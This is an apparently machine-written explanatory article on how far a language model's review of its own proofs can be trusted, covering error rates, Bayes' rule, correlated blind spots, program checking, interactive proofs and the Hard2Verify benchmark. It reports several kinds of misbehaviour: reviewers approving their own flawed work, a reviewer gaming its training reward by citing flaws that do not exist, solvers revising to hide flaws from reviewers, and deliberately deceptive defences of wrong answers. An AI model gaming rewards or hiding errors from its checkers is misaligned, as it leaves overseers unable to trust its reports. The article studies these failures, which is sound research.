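# Can a language model's review of its own solution be trusted, and how can reviewing models be audited?

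## What a model's review is and what it is evidence of

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, now write mathematical proofs and computer programs, and people increasingly ask the same models to check that work. The model that produces a solution is the solver, and the model that judges it is the reviewer, which papers often call a verifier, critic or judge. When one model does both, the check is a self-review. Most reviews end in a verdict, and a favourable verdict is an approval. The best evidence on how much an approval should raise confidence in a solution comes from mathematics and code, where people can establish by other means whether the work is right.

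In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) gave a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek a problem and asked it to reply with a full proof followed by a "Self Evaluation", which analyzed the key steps and gave the proof a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose a proof written to this prompt has A > B and C > D at step 1, and concludes at step 2 that A − C > B − D. The evaluation reads "Step 1: correct. Step 2: correct", and the score is 1. But step 2 doesn't follow, since 5 > 4 and 3 > 0, while 5 − 3 is smaller than 4 − 0. A reader who misses the error, or who has forty pages to get through, must decide how much the evaluation adds, given that it would read exactly the same under a sound proof. Shao and colleagues observed that, before they trained their model to evaluate itself, it tended to claim that its proof was correct when it wrote and evaluated the proof in one reply, even where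 a separate reviewer easily found flaws.

Readers now have to make that decision about hundreds of manuscripts at once. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts in which an internal model reported progress on mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three within a day because a sign error had broken an argument in one and the other two depended on it. A line-by-line check is meant to catch such errors, but no human referee can check 722 manuscripts that way in a day.

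### Forms and arrangements

A review can be a one-word overall verdict, "correct" or "incorrect". It can be a score, as in the DeepSeek prompt, where 0.5 stands for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or omits details. It can also be a set of step verdicts, one for each step. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, asked reviewers for a yes or no on every step and counted the overall verdict as "incorrect" if the reviewer marked any step wrong. In another of their tasks, the reviewer names only the first step that contains a mistake.

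The fullest form of review is a written critique. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, prompt their reviewer for a final verdict, a list of findings that quotes the passage containing each problem, and a step-by-step log of its check of the solution. The reviewer must classify each problem as a critical error, which breaks the argument, or a justification gap, where the conclusion may hold but the argument for it is incomplete.

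Even a long critique usually gives a reader less to check where it approves a step than where it reports an error. Huang and Yang's prompt demands a detailed explanation of every error but accepts a brief justification for a correct step. A prompt reproduced in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) asks for one or two sentences per step and tells the reviewer to leave out its scratch work. This matters because a reported error gives the reader a specific place to check. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, the mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged a mistake in five, and inspection confirmed all five. The papers it didn't flag came with no comparable place to check. One remedy is to make the reviewer write more. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*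 (2026) has it expand each step into a finer derivation, on the theory that spelling out the details exposes errors that ordinary reading misses. This also gives readers something to inspect when the reviewer approves a step.

Reviews also differ in their context and in which model does the reviewing. The review may come in the same reply as the solution, as in the DeepSeek case, or in a later turn of the same conversation, with all the earlier work still visible. A fresh-context review happens in a new conversation that contains the solution but none of the work that led to it. All of these can be self-reviews. A different model can also review the solution. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) distinguish reviewers in the solver's own model family from reviewers in another family. Cross-family review is review by a model from a different developer or model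 line.

### How much an approval adds

A reviewer has two error rates. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong solutions that it approves, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct solutions that it rejects. Someone holding an approved proof wants to know the precision of approval, which is the share of approved solutions that are correct. Precision depends on both error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all solutions that are correct, regardless of what the reviewer decides.

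Bayes' rule connects them. Write p for the base rate, α for the false acceptance rate and β for the share of correct solutions that the reviewer approves (one minus the false rejection rate). Then

precision = pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α).

The chance that an approved solution is correct depends on the share of correct solutions the reviewer is given, as well as on the reviewer's accuracy. Suppose a reviewer approves 95% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones. If 500 of 1,000 solutions are correct, it approves 475 correct solutions and 200 wrong ones, so about 70% of the approved solutions are correct. If only 100 are correct, it approves 95 correct solutions and 360 wrong ones, so about 21% of the approved solutions are correct.

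An approval's effect is easier to see in odds, the chance of being correct divided by the chance of being wrong. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) states that an approval multiplies the odds of correctness by the likelihood ratio, β/α. Here the ratio is 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, so odds of 1 to 1 become 2.4 to 1, and odds of 1 to 9 become 2.4 to 9. The ratio stays the same whatever the reader believed beforehand, so it measures how much evidence an approval carries. At a ratio of 1, an approval changes nothing. A reviewer that never approved wrong work would have an infinite ratio, and its approval would prove the work correct.

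A ratio of 2.4 is realistic for a general-purpose model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of noisy reviewers, cites one with 33.6% false acceptances and 16.2% false rejections on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems. If those are shares of the wrong and the correct answers respectively, the ratio is about 2.5. The survey also cites AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical answers, which approved only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Although it rejected more correct answers than the first model, its ratio is about 30, so its approval is about twelve times as strong a sign that an answer is correct.

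| Reviewer | Likelihood ratio | Precision at 10% base rate | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 1 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Worked example | 2.4 | 21% | 70% | 96% |
| General model on MATH-500 | 2.5 | 22% | 71% | 96% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 30 | 77% | 97% | 99.6% |

The last row probably overstates how well AceMath reviews, since the wrong answers in that test were artificial corruptions, which a reviewer may find easier to catch than natural mistakes. Still, the table shows why leniency makes a reviewer's approval much weaker evidence. Halving the false acceptance rate doubles the likelihood ratio, while a reviewer that already approves 95% of correct work can barely raise the ratio by approving more of it.

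The same calculation applies to rejections. The reviewer in the worked example rejects 60% of wrong solutions and 5% of correct ones, so its rejection multiplies the odds that a solution is wrong by twelve, making it much stronger evidence than its approval. Even so, most rejections can be mistaken when wrong solutions are rare. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that look for fabricated citations, calculates that if 2% of citations are fabricated, only about 16% of those flagged by its best independent model would actually be fabricated.

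Base rates differ widely between current systems. First Proof is a series of research-level problem sets for AI, with experts refereeing the proofs. For its October 2026 round of ten problems, *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) lists nine correct solutions from the system ProofCouncil, seven from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, four from MerLean and none from Humanize. If we take those counts at face value, an approval from the reviewer in the worked example would move a ProofCouncil proof from 90% to 96% and a MerLean proof from 40% to 61%, and would leave a Humanize proof at 0%. The base rate for individual steps is also no guide to the base rate for whole proofs. In Pandit and colleagues' data, more than half of the steps written by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

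Experts can sometimes measure a reviewer's precision directly by checking the proofs it approves. *QED* (2026) describes a system for proving open problems whose reviewer, running on GPT-5.5, approved 17 of 214 candidate proofs. Specialists then accepted all 17. The sample is small, and the result doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were correct. But if most of the rejected proofs were wrong, the reviewer's record is far more impressive than it would be if the solver were nearly always right.

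For this arithmetic to hold, the two rates have to describe solutions like the one being reviewed, and rates measured on other solvers' mistakes may not apply to the reviewer's own. A model that relied on a false lemma when solving may well accept it again when reviewing. Repeated reviews can also share a blind spot. Aksu shows that the ratios for independent approvals multiply, so five approvals with a ratio of 2.4 each would raise a 10% base rate to about 89%. If all five reviews would miss an error at the same step, however, they provide no more evidence than one.

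### Accurate verdicts and warranted approvals

If 90% of the work is correct, a reviewer that approves everything without reading it is right 90% of the time. But its false acceptance rate is 100%, so its approvals are no evidence that the work is correct. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) had eight models judge one another's answers on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so approving all its answers would have been about 81% accurate. Claude Sonnet 5 was only slightly better, judging those answers with 84% accuracy. The researchers calculate that using its judgments to estimate GPT-5.5's score would take about four times as many human-graded answers as grading a random sample directly.

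Balanced accuracy partly fixes this problem. It averages the share of correct work that the reviewer approves and the share of wrong work that it rejects, so a reviewer that approves everything scores 50% however good the solver is. For this reason, *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues for it as the standard measure for model judges, and *Verification Mirage* (2026) uses it to study self-review on medical images.

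Accuracy, balanced or not, is measured over many verdicts, and a reader often has only one. That reader also wants to know whether the approval is warranted, meaning that it rests on checks that would have failed had the solution been wrong. A hollow review reads like checking, but its verdict does not depend on whether the work is right. "Step 2: correct" under the botched inequality might come from a hollow review or from a real check that went wrong. Only the hollow review would have produced the same line whatever step 2 contained.

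A review can reach the right verdict for bad reasons. In an example from *Judging the Justification* (2026), two reviews compare the same pair of answers and both prefer the correct one. One review identifies the conversion error in the wrong answer. The other calls the erroneous result factually correct and bases its preference largely on presentation. Scoring only the verdicts would rate the two reviews equally. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a more systematic case. OpenAI's gpt-oss, acting as judge, worked through the problem when it had no agreement between other participants to rely on. When it had opening statements from both a proposer and a critic, it took shortcuts, including in some cases where its verdict was correct. Shao and colleagues encountered the same difficulty in training. A reviewer rewarded only for matching the experts' score on a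 flawed proof can earn full reward while citing flaws that do not exist. They therefore added a meta-review, a review of the review, which checks whether the reported problems are real and justify the score.

The two questions remain separate even when a reviewer's error rates are known exactly. Suppose a reviewer checks six solutions in ten, never passing a wrong one, and approves the other four without checking them. It approves 40% of wrong solutions and, if its checks occasionally reject a correct one, about 95% of correct solutions, which are the rates in the worked example. But the 2.4 is now an average over approvals that are conclusive and approvals that are no evidence at all, and both kinds may read alike. Telling them apart requires a test other than counting errors. An auditor can insert a known mistake (a planted error) and see whether the verdict changes, and can use the same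 item without the mistake (a clean twin) to catch false alarms.

### Where ground truth comes from

Every rate above requires ground truth, a standard of correctness independent of the reviewer. For a proof in ordinary language, this usually means expert grading, which is slow. Pandit and colleagues' 200 solutions, containing 1,860 steps, took more than 500 hours of human work. Expert grading can also arrive after an initial judgment has been made. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that the company at first thought one proof in the February round was likely correct, but changed its mind after the official commentary and further analysis by mathematicians. OpenAI's process had included an exchange between the solver and ChatGPT, partly for verification.

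Checking answers against known ones takes less work, and a program can do it instantly, but as Shao and colleagues stress, a correct answer does not guarantee correct reasoning. For code, running the solution can show whether it is correct. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), a study of agents that work through a command line, replays each candidate solution and applies the benchmark's official grader. Labellers of the agents' own checks may not guess whether the solution is right, which keeps the record of what an agent checked separate from the record of whether it succeeded.

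Proof assistants such as Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, give mathematics the strictest standard of checking. The model that found the arguments in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* also formalised each one in Lean. Because Lean checked the proofs, accepting them no longer depended on trusting the model. A human still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

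### Three views of self-review

Some researchers hold that checking a solution is easier than finding one, so a model can catch errors that it could not avoid making. Huang and Yang used one model as both solver and reviewer, required five clean reviews before accepting a proof, and solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They say their reviewer seldom misses a critical error, but they did not measure its error rates. *VeriHarness* (2026) adds that a reviewing pass can use information the solving pass lacked, such as rival attempts at the same problem or a source looked up to check one doubtful claim.

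Others think self-review is weak and give weight only to outside checks by experts, executed tests, proof checkers or, in some accounts, unrelated models. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using models in economic theory, accepts a single self-checked pass for exploratory work but warns that "self-flagging has a structural ceiling". Lu and colleagues studied 37 models and found that self-review brought the smallest gains of any arrangement they tried.

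The third view is that the question has no general answer, because it depends on the reviewer's measured error rates with a given solver and kind of task. Lu and colleagues take this approach, measuring what a reviewer contributes by subtracting the base rate of correct solutions from the precision of its approvals. This view is mainly a way of deciding between the other two, since optimists should expect a likelihood ratio well above 1 when a model reviews its own work, and sceptics should expect one close to 1.

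## Theory: when checking adds information to solving

Optimism about self-review rests on the fact that checking an answer often takes far less work than finding it, which people noticed long before language models. Solving a hard Sudoku means trying many candidates against the constraints, while checking a finished grid only requires reading nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (Wei) uses this example, and *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) gives a more extreme one. If someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes, a computer can confirm the factors in a split second, but recovering them from the product is practically impossible. When a language model judges answers better than it produces them, researchers call the difference a generation-verification gap.

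These checks are informative more because they don't repeat the solver's reasoning than because they are fast. Multiplying two factors doesn't require knowing how to find them, so whatever led a solver to the wrong factors doesn't affect the multiplication. By contrast, Wei lists adding two 900-digit numbers among the tasks where checking takes about as long as solving. The obvious check is to add the numbers again, and someone who carries digits wrongly will probably get the same wrong sum twice.

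No theorem shows that checking is easier than solving in general. Factoring is easy to check because it belongs to NP, roughly the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Micali (2000) points out in *Computationally Sound Proofs* that even within NP, the widely believed conjecture P ≠ NP implies a large gap between checking and solving only for some inputs, which may be rare. Outside NP, checking can be harder than solving. Wei gives the example of an essay, which may take longer to fact-check than to write.

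### Why prose proofs are different

Checking a proof in ordinary language is often more like checking a long addition than checking factors. In the earlier inequality example, the solver assumed that one inequality can be subtracted from another. A reviewer who tries a few numbers catches the mistake at once, but one who believes the same false rule applies it, reaches the same line and approves, because nothing in the written proof shows that the rule is false.

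Research-level proofs make this worse because they leave so much out. When a solver writes that "the remaining cases are similar", a reviewer can confirm it only by working through those cases. If the solver skipped a case because it did not notice that the case was different, the reviewer can catch the error only by noticing the difference that the solver missed.

Self-review can still be useful despite this argument. A dropped sign doesn't come from a missing insight, and a second reading may well catch it. A reviewer also has a definite claim to test and can look for a counterexample, which the solver may never have done. Self-review is probably better at catching slips than misconceptions.

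Checking regains its advantage when proofs are formal, because every step is explicit and a fixed set of rules decides whether it is allowed. *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (Babai, Fortnow and colleagues, 1991) goes further and proves that a computer can rewrite any formal proof so that a small randomised checker needs to read only a tiny part of it. Random spot checks would probably miss a single invalid line among thousands in an ordinary proof, but the rewriting makes them likely to expose an invalid proof. The theorem must also be written in an error-correcting code, because otherwise the proof might establish a slightly different statement without the checker detecting it. These results apply to a prose argument only after someone has formalised it.

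Experiments on language models have produced conflicting evidence on whether verifying is easier than solving. Pandit and colleagues had three models review their own solutions and compared the share of steps each model judged correctly with the share it had written correctly. The share judged correctly was consistently higher, which they take as a sign that verifying is easier. But a model that approved every step would score the same on both measures, so the result shows only that the models caught more wrong steps than they rejected right ones. *Rethinking LLMs as Verifiers* reports that models were often less accurate at judging solutions than at solving the same tasks, which included multiple-choice questions, programming and multi-step problems. The models accepted correct work more reliably than they rejected wrong work, and they missed small errors in nearly correct solutions.

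Training may also close any gap between a model's solving and checking. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes a theory in which repeated self-improvement makes the two converge. If a model has already learned all it can from its own reviews, another review of the same kind adds little.

### Program checking

Computer scientists worked out in the 1980s how to trust an answer from an untrusted source. Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, introduced the program checker, a procedure that tests a program's output on one particular input. Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, give the full definition. The checker receives a program P, an input I and a confidence level k, and it may run P on other inputs as well. It must satisfy two conditions:

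- If P is right on every input, the checker outputs "CORRECT" with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k.
- If P is wrong on I, the checker outputs "BUGGY" with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k.

Both conditions must hold for every program P that halts, including one written to fool the checker. At k = 20, the checker accepts a wrong output less than once in a million runs. If P is right on I but wrong on some other input, the checker may give either verdict. Mori and Itoh note that a checker's approval covers only the output on the specified input.

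Every computable problem has a trivial checker, which runs a correct program for the same problem and compares the answers. Kompella and Adleman exclude it by requiring a useful checker to run much faster than any program that solves the problem. A language model that reviews a proof by solving the problem again performs the trivial check, but with no assurance that it solves the problem correctly.

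Their main example is modular exponentiation, the operation behind RSA encryption, which finds the remainder when a^b is divided by m. The checker relies on the identity a^b · a^f = a^(b+f). Suppose a program returns 4 as the remainder when 3^5 is divided by 7. The checker picks a random f, say 2, and runs the program on 3^2 and 3^7. The program returns 2 and 3, both correct. By the identity, 4 × 2 should then leave a remainder of 3, but it leaves 1. The checker has found an error without computing 3^5, whose true remainder is 5.

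A wrong answer could go undetected if the program's other answers were wrong in a matching way. The checker therefore first uses similar identities to test that the program is right for most exponents. After that, a random f is reasonably likely to expose a wrong answer, and repeating the test with fresh values makes the chance of missing one as small as the user wants.

Here a program's own answers provide the evidence against it, so self-review can work in principle. The identity makes this possible by relating the disputed answer to the program's answers on other, randomly chosen inputs. Asking for 3^5 again would achieve little. As Babai and colleagues remark about very large computations, repeating one does not protect against a systematic error in the implementation.

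### Interactive proofs and soundness

According to Mori and Itoh, program checking began as an application of interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions a powerful but untrusted prover. A grant abstract on Grantome gives the example of deciding whether two graphs (networks of points and lines) are the same apart from their labels. A program that reports they are the same can supply the relabelling for anyone to check, but it has nothing comparable to supply when it reports that they differ.

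The verifier can still test the claim. It secretly picks one of the two graphs at random, scrambles the labels and asks the prover which graph it started from. If the graphs differ in more than their labels, a capable prover answers correctly every time. If they don't, the scrambled copy could equally have come from either graph, so even a prover with unlimited computing power is right only half the time. A prover making a false claim therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering correctly 20 rounds in a row.

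The theory requires completeness, meaning that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted, and soundness, meaning that a false claim has at most a small chance of acceptance, whatever the prover does. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses the strictest form of soundness, in which the verifier must reject every incorrect proof of every problem. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026), which uses interactive proofs to test language-model agents, allows a small probability of error. In six of its task families, a false claim passes with probability below 1/2^23, or about one in eight million, even if the agent chooses its strategy to exploit the verifier.

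That probability is a false acceptance rate, but it is an upper limit for every possible solver, whereas a benchmark measures an average over whichever errors happen to be in it. Suppose a reviewer approves 2% of the wrong proofs in a benchmark, all of them because it accepts any plausible-sounding lemma that the solver invents. If another solver's wrong proofs always rest on an invented lemma, the same reviewer would approve all of them. This can happen even if the solver isn't trying to deceive anyone. A system that keeps generating proofs until one passes, or trains the solver on the reviewer's approvals, selects for the errors that the reviewer misses.

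Even ordinary improvement in the solver can change how often a reviewer approves wrong answers. In *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini review answers to school-level maths problems from Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. It approved 12% of the wrong answers from the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, and 55% of those from the 14-billion-parameter model. The rate then levelled off. Rajput and colleagues attribute the rise to stronger models making subtler errors. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter solver on corrections to the answers that the reviewer rejected. Judging by the reviewer's verdicts, the solver's error rate was about 3% throughout, but the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. These are small, older models and each training run used a single random seed, but the gap between the two error rates is far too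 large to be due to chance.

### Conditions for a model reviewer

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) ask in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* what a soundness guarantee requires when the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person who sometimes makes mistakes. In their running example, a model proposes a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser first writes a complete list of J requirements, such as "Lee's two sessions do not overlap". In each round, the organiser draws one requirement at random and checks it against the records. If the schedule has a conflict, at least one requirement fails, so a correctly executed check passes with probability at most q = 1 − 1/J, whatever the model says.

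The organiser may also misread a record. If the organiser carries out each check correctly with probability at least c, the chance that a false claim passes a round is at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The evidence value starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄, and a failed check sets it to zero and ends the review with a rejection. The organiser accepts when the value reaches 1/δ, where δ is the tolerated probability of accepting a false claim. A false claim passes each check with probability at most q̄, so its evidence value cannot grow on average. A quantity that starts at 1, never becomes negative and does not grow on average has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ. The guarantee therefore holds against every strategy, including one that adapts to the organiser's questions.

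This method can require many checks. With 100 requirements, c = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the organiser needs 332 passed checks. Each check also gives a sound schedule another chance to fail, and at 90% reliability per check, its guaranteed chance of passing all 332 is practically zero. The method becomes usable when each check is more likely to expose an error. For example, one randomised test of a claimed matrix product exposes a wrong result at least half the time. In an example with assumed figures for human reliability, five such tests keep the chance of false acceptance below 3.3%. Multiplying the matrices out by hand gives a bound of 6.2%, because a person is more likely to make a mistake in the longer calculation.

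A model reviewer in the organiser's place would need justified values of q and c. The value of q must hold after any exchange with the solver, and the value of c must hold even when the solver's text makes the check harder to carry out. The claim must stay fixed, since a revised proof starts a new review, and the acceptance threshold must be set in advance. Zhang and colleagues state explicitly that a success rate averaged over tasks is not evidence for such bounds.

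A prompt to check every step of a prose proof can meet part of the conditions, because a flawed proof has at least one bad step and going through all the steps will reach it. But if there is even one kind of bad step that the reviewer never recognises, no value of c above zero holds for every claim. Then q̄ is 1, so each passed check multiplies the evidence by 1 and repeating the check adds nothing. This can happen even if the reviewer judges 99% of steps correctly on average. A proof assistant such as Lean meets the conditions for the formal statement it checks.

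Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which Claude Sonnet 4.6, the solver, defended its answers and Claude Haiku 4.5, the reviewer, questioned them. An approval counted only if the solver had not changed its answer. The reviewer followed no prescribed checks, so the guarantees don't apply, but the simulations show that an average may poorly predict the result on the next set of questions.

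| Question set | Wrong answers approved | Correct answers approved | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) | 4.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (harder) | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) | 0.8 |

An approval was useful evidence on the first set but no evidence of correctness on the second, harder set, though the solver and reviewer were the same. *Trust but Verify* (2026) attributes the difference to the reviewer working near the limit of its competence, where it misses flaws and raises spurious objections. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewing, kept a ratio of about 2 on the harder set. In another test on GPQA Diamond, the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, and Haiku approved 6% to 9% of these defences. That range covers only two deceptive strategies, and a soundness bound would have to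 cover every possible strategy.

### What repeated approvals are worth

By Aksu's rule, several weak approvals can together provide strong evidence if they are independent, because their likelihood ratios multiply. A simple model shows what happens when the review passes are not independent because they share a blind spot.

Let b be the share of flawed solutions whose flaws the reviewer never sees. Suppose each pass catches any other flawed solution with probability d, and that a system accepts a solution only if every pass approves it. The share b gets through however many passes there are. Of the remaining 1 − b, a fraction 1 − d survives the first pass, (1 − d)^2 survives two, and (1 − d)^n survives n. The false acceptance rate after n passes is therefore

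b + (1 − b)(1 − d)^n.

With b = 0.15 and d = 0.5, a single pass approves 57.5% of flawed solutions. Five passes reduce this to about 18%, and additional passes can't reduce it below 15%. If the passes were independent, each with the same 57.5% approval rate, five would approve 6% of flawed solutions and twenty would approve almost none.

Each pass removes solutions whose flaws the reviewer can see, so those with flaws in its blind spot make up a growing share of the flawed solutions that remain. Out of 100 flawed solutions, about 58 survive the first pass, including 15 with flaws the reviewer can't see. About 18 survive five passes, including the same 15. A sixth pass would catch only about 8% of the remaining flawed solutions, although the reviewer is no worse than before.

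Requiring every pass to accept a proof also means rejecting more correct proofs. If each pass independently rejects a correct proof 2% of the time, a fraction 0.98^n of correct proofs survives n passes. Only about 27% would survive 64 passes, the number Shao and colleagues used at DeepSeek.

| Passes, all approving | Flawed solutions accepted, shared blind spot | Flawed solutions accepted, independent passes | Correct proofs accepted | Likelihood ratio with blind spot |
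|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5% | 57.5% | 98% | 1.7 |
| 5 | 17.7% | 6.3% | 90% | 5.1 |
| 8 | 15.3% | 1.2% | 85% | 5.5 |
| 20 | 15.0% | 0.002% | 67% | 4.5 |
| 64 | 15.0% | practically 0% | 27% | 1.8 |

Surprisingly, with these numbers a unanimous approval is strongest at eight passes, and by 64 it is hardly stronger evidence than a single approval (last column). The extra passes keep removing correct solutions but no longer remove flawed ones.

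These values of b and d are illustrative, and the mathematical model is simplified. It sorts flawed solutions into two kinds, although some flaws are merely hard to see. It treats the passes as independent given the solution, so it describes fresh samples from a reviewer whose verdicts vary. A second pass would add nothing if the reviewer gave the same verdict every time. The mathematical model also assumes that every correct proof has the same 2% chance of being rejected in each pass. If the false alarms fall repeatedly on the same few proofs, perhaps those with an unusual style, far more than 27% of correct proofs would survive. In the extreme case, where the reviewer always rejects the same 2% of correct proofs and never the others, 98% would pass all 64 reviews.

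*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) lets the chance of a false approval vary continuously across wrong solutions, rather than dividing them sharply into two kinds. In one example, half the solutions are correct, and the reviewer never rejects a correct one but approves a wrong one 30% of the time on average. If verdicts on the same solution are moderately correlated, 95.3% of the solutions that pass five reviews are correct. Assuming independence would give 99.8%, which understates the share of wrong solutions about twentyfold. As reviews are added, the failure rate falls much more slowly than independence predicts, although it has no fixed floor unless some errors always pass. When the chance of approving correct work also varies, further reviews can eventually do harm, even if the first one helps.

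All these calculations also assume that the solver does not respond to the reviews. Many systems return the reviewer's objections to the solver and ask for a revision. The revision can fix mistakes, but it can also hide a flaw from the reviewer without fixing it, so that b rises from round to round. The guarantees of Zhang and colleagues do not cover repeated revision and review either.

A system can get below the floor only by reducing b, which more passes by the same reviewer cannot do. Han recommends changing the model family, the kind of check or the source of evidence. If two reviewers each have a 15% blind spot, only about 2% of flawed solutions can escape both indefinitely when the blind spots are unrelated, but 15% can when they coincide. The actual overlap has to be measured. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from reviewers in another model family than from self-review.

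## Benchmarks: do step verdicts match expert judgement?

Measuring a reviewer's error rates on proofs takes experts who can say where each solution goes wrong. The mistakes should also be ones that models made while trying to solve the problem, not errors inserted on purpose.

ProcessBench, an early benchmark from 2024, asked the reviewer to read a solution paragraph by paragraph and name the first one with an error, or report that there was none. The problems ranged from school arithmetic to Olympiad questions, but Pandit and colleagues estimate that only about 10% were open-ended. Most had a single final answer, so a reviewer that already had the correct answer could often spot a bad solution without following the argument. A good score was a poor guide to performance on harder material. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B scored 58 out of 100 on ProcessBench but only 2.5 on the same task in Hard2Verify,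 the benchmark that Pandit and colleagues published in October 2025.

### Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues took 80 problems from recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, a contest for university students. They asked three frontier models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, to prove each one in numbered steps. Removing degenerate answers and those that crammed everything into a few dense steps left the 200 solutions and 1,860 steps mentioned earlier. Fifty-two annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, labelled them. A first grading took 90 minutes on average, and three rounds of review followed.

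The annotators marked a step wrong if it contained a mistake, used a theorem whose conditions did not hold, or relied on an earlier wrong step. For example, if step 1 claims that 1 + 1 = 3 and step 2 adds 5 to get 8, both steps are wrong. When a solver wrote that a case followed by a similar argument, the annotators had to confirm that it did. They marked 1,080 steps (58%) correct and 780 wrong.

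The 29 reviewers were 23 general models and six process reward models, which developers train specifically to score steps. Pandit and colleagues report the main results as two averages. Let t be the share of correct steps that a reviewer approves and n the share of wrong steps that it rejects. Balanced accuracy is A = (t + n)/2, and balanced F1 is the harmonic mean F = 2tn/(t + n), which drops sharply if either rate is low. It follows that t + n = 2A and tn = AF, so the two rates are

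A ± √(A(A − F)).

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 56.17% and a balanced F1 of 24.66%, which means it judged about 98% of one kind of step correctly and 14% of the other. GPT-5's scores of 86.53% and 85.83% give about 94% and 79%. The formula doesn't show which rate is for correct steps and which is for wrong ones, but the paper's appendix lists them separately, and the higher rate is for correct steps in both models. GPT-4.1 therefore approved about 98% of the correct steps and 86% of the wrong ones.

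| Reviewer | Correct steps approved | Wrong steps approved | Correct solutions approved (of 42) | Wrong solutions approved (of 158) | Precision of approval, solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 21% | 36 | 10 | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 21% | 34 | 15 | 69% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95% | 38% | 37 | 32 | 54% |
| o3 | 95% | 38% | 38 | 38 | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 56% | 41 | 65 | 39% |
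| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 86% | 41 | 126 | 25% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98% | 90% | 41 | 132 | 24% |

The share of correct steps approved hardly changes from the top of the table to the bottom, while the share of wrong steps approved more than quadruples. Pandit and colleagues found the same pattern across the general models, with weaker reviewers marking nearly every step correct. A step approval from GPT-5 has a likelihood ratio of 4.4, compared with 1.1 for GPT-4.1. The models' ranking as reviewers roughly follows how well they solve hard problems, so the researchers suggest that a reviewer needs some minimum solving ability.

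The steps that reviewers wrongly approved were often incomplete rather than plainly false. Pandit and colleagues examined Seed-OSS-36B, a ByteDance model that approved 63% of wrong steps. In one solution, it approved a step where Gemini had proved an equality at a single point and then used it as though it held everywhere. In another, it approved a step where Claude split a number into a whole part and a remainder, and covered the case where the whole part was odd but ignored a case where it was even.

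Many of the 780 wrong steps, about five per wrong solution, are wrong only because they build on an earlier error. A reviewer that spots the original mistake but approves the steps that depend on it will have a high false acceptance rate for steps. Rates for whole solutions avoid this problem.

### From steps to whole solutions

The published percentages imply that 42 of the 200 solutions were correct throughout. GPT-5 approved 36 of these and 10 of the 158 wrong solutions, so 78% of the solutions it approved were correct. For GPT-4.1, the figure was only 25%, compared with 21% of all solutions.

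GPT-5's false acceptance rate was 21% for steps but only 6% for solutions, because an objection to any step, even a mistaken one, is enough to reject a solution. Pandit and colleagues also checked whether the first step that a reviewer marked wrong was the first that the experts had marked wrong. Applying the formula to those scores shows that GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 wrong solutions but located the first error in only 107. Gemini rejected 143 and located the first error in 81. In the remaining rejections, the reviewer either objected to a step that the experts had accepted or approved the first error and objected to a later step, so some of these rejections were probably luck.

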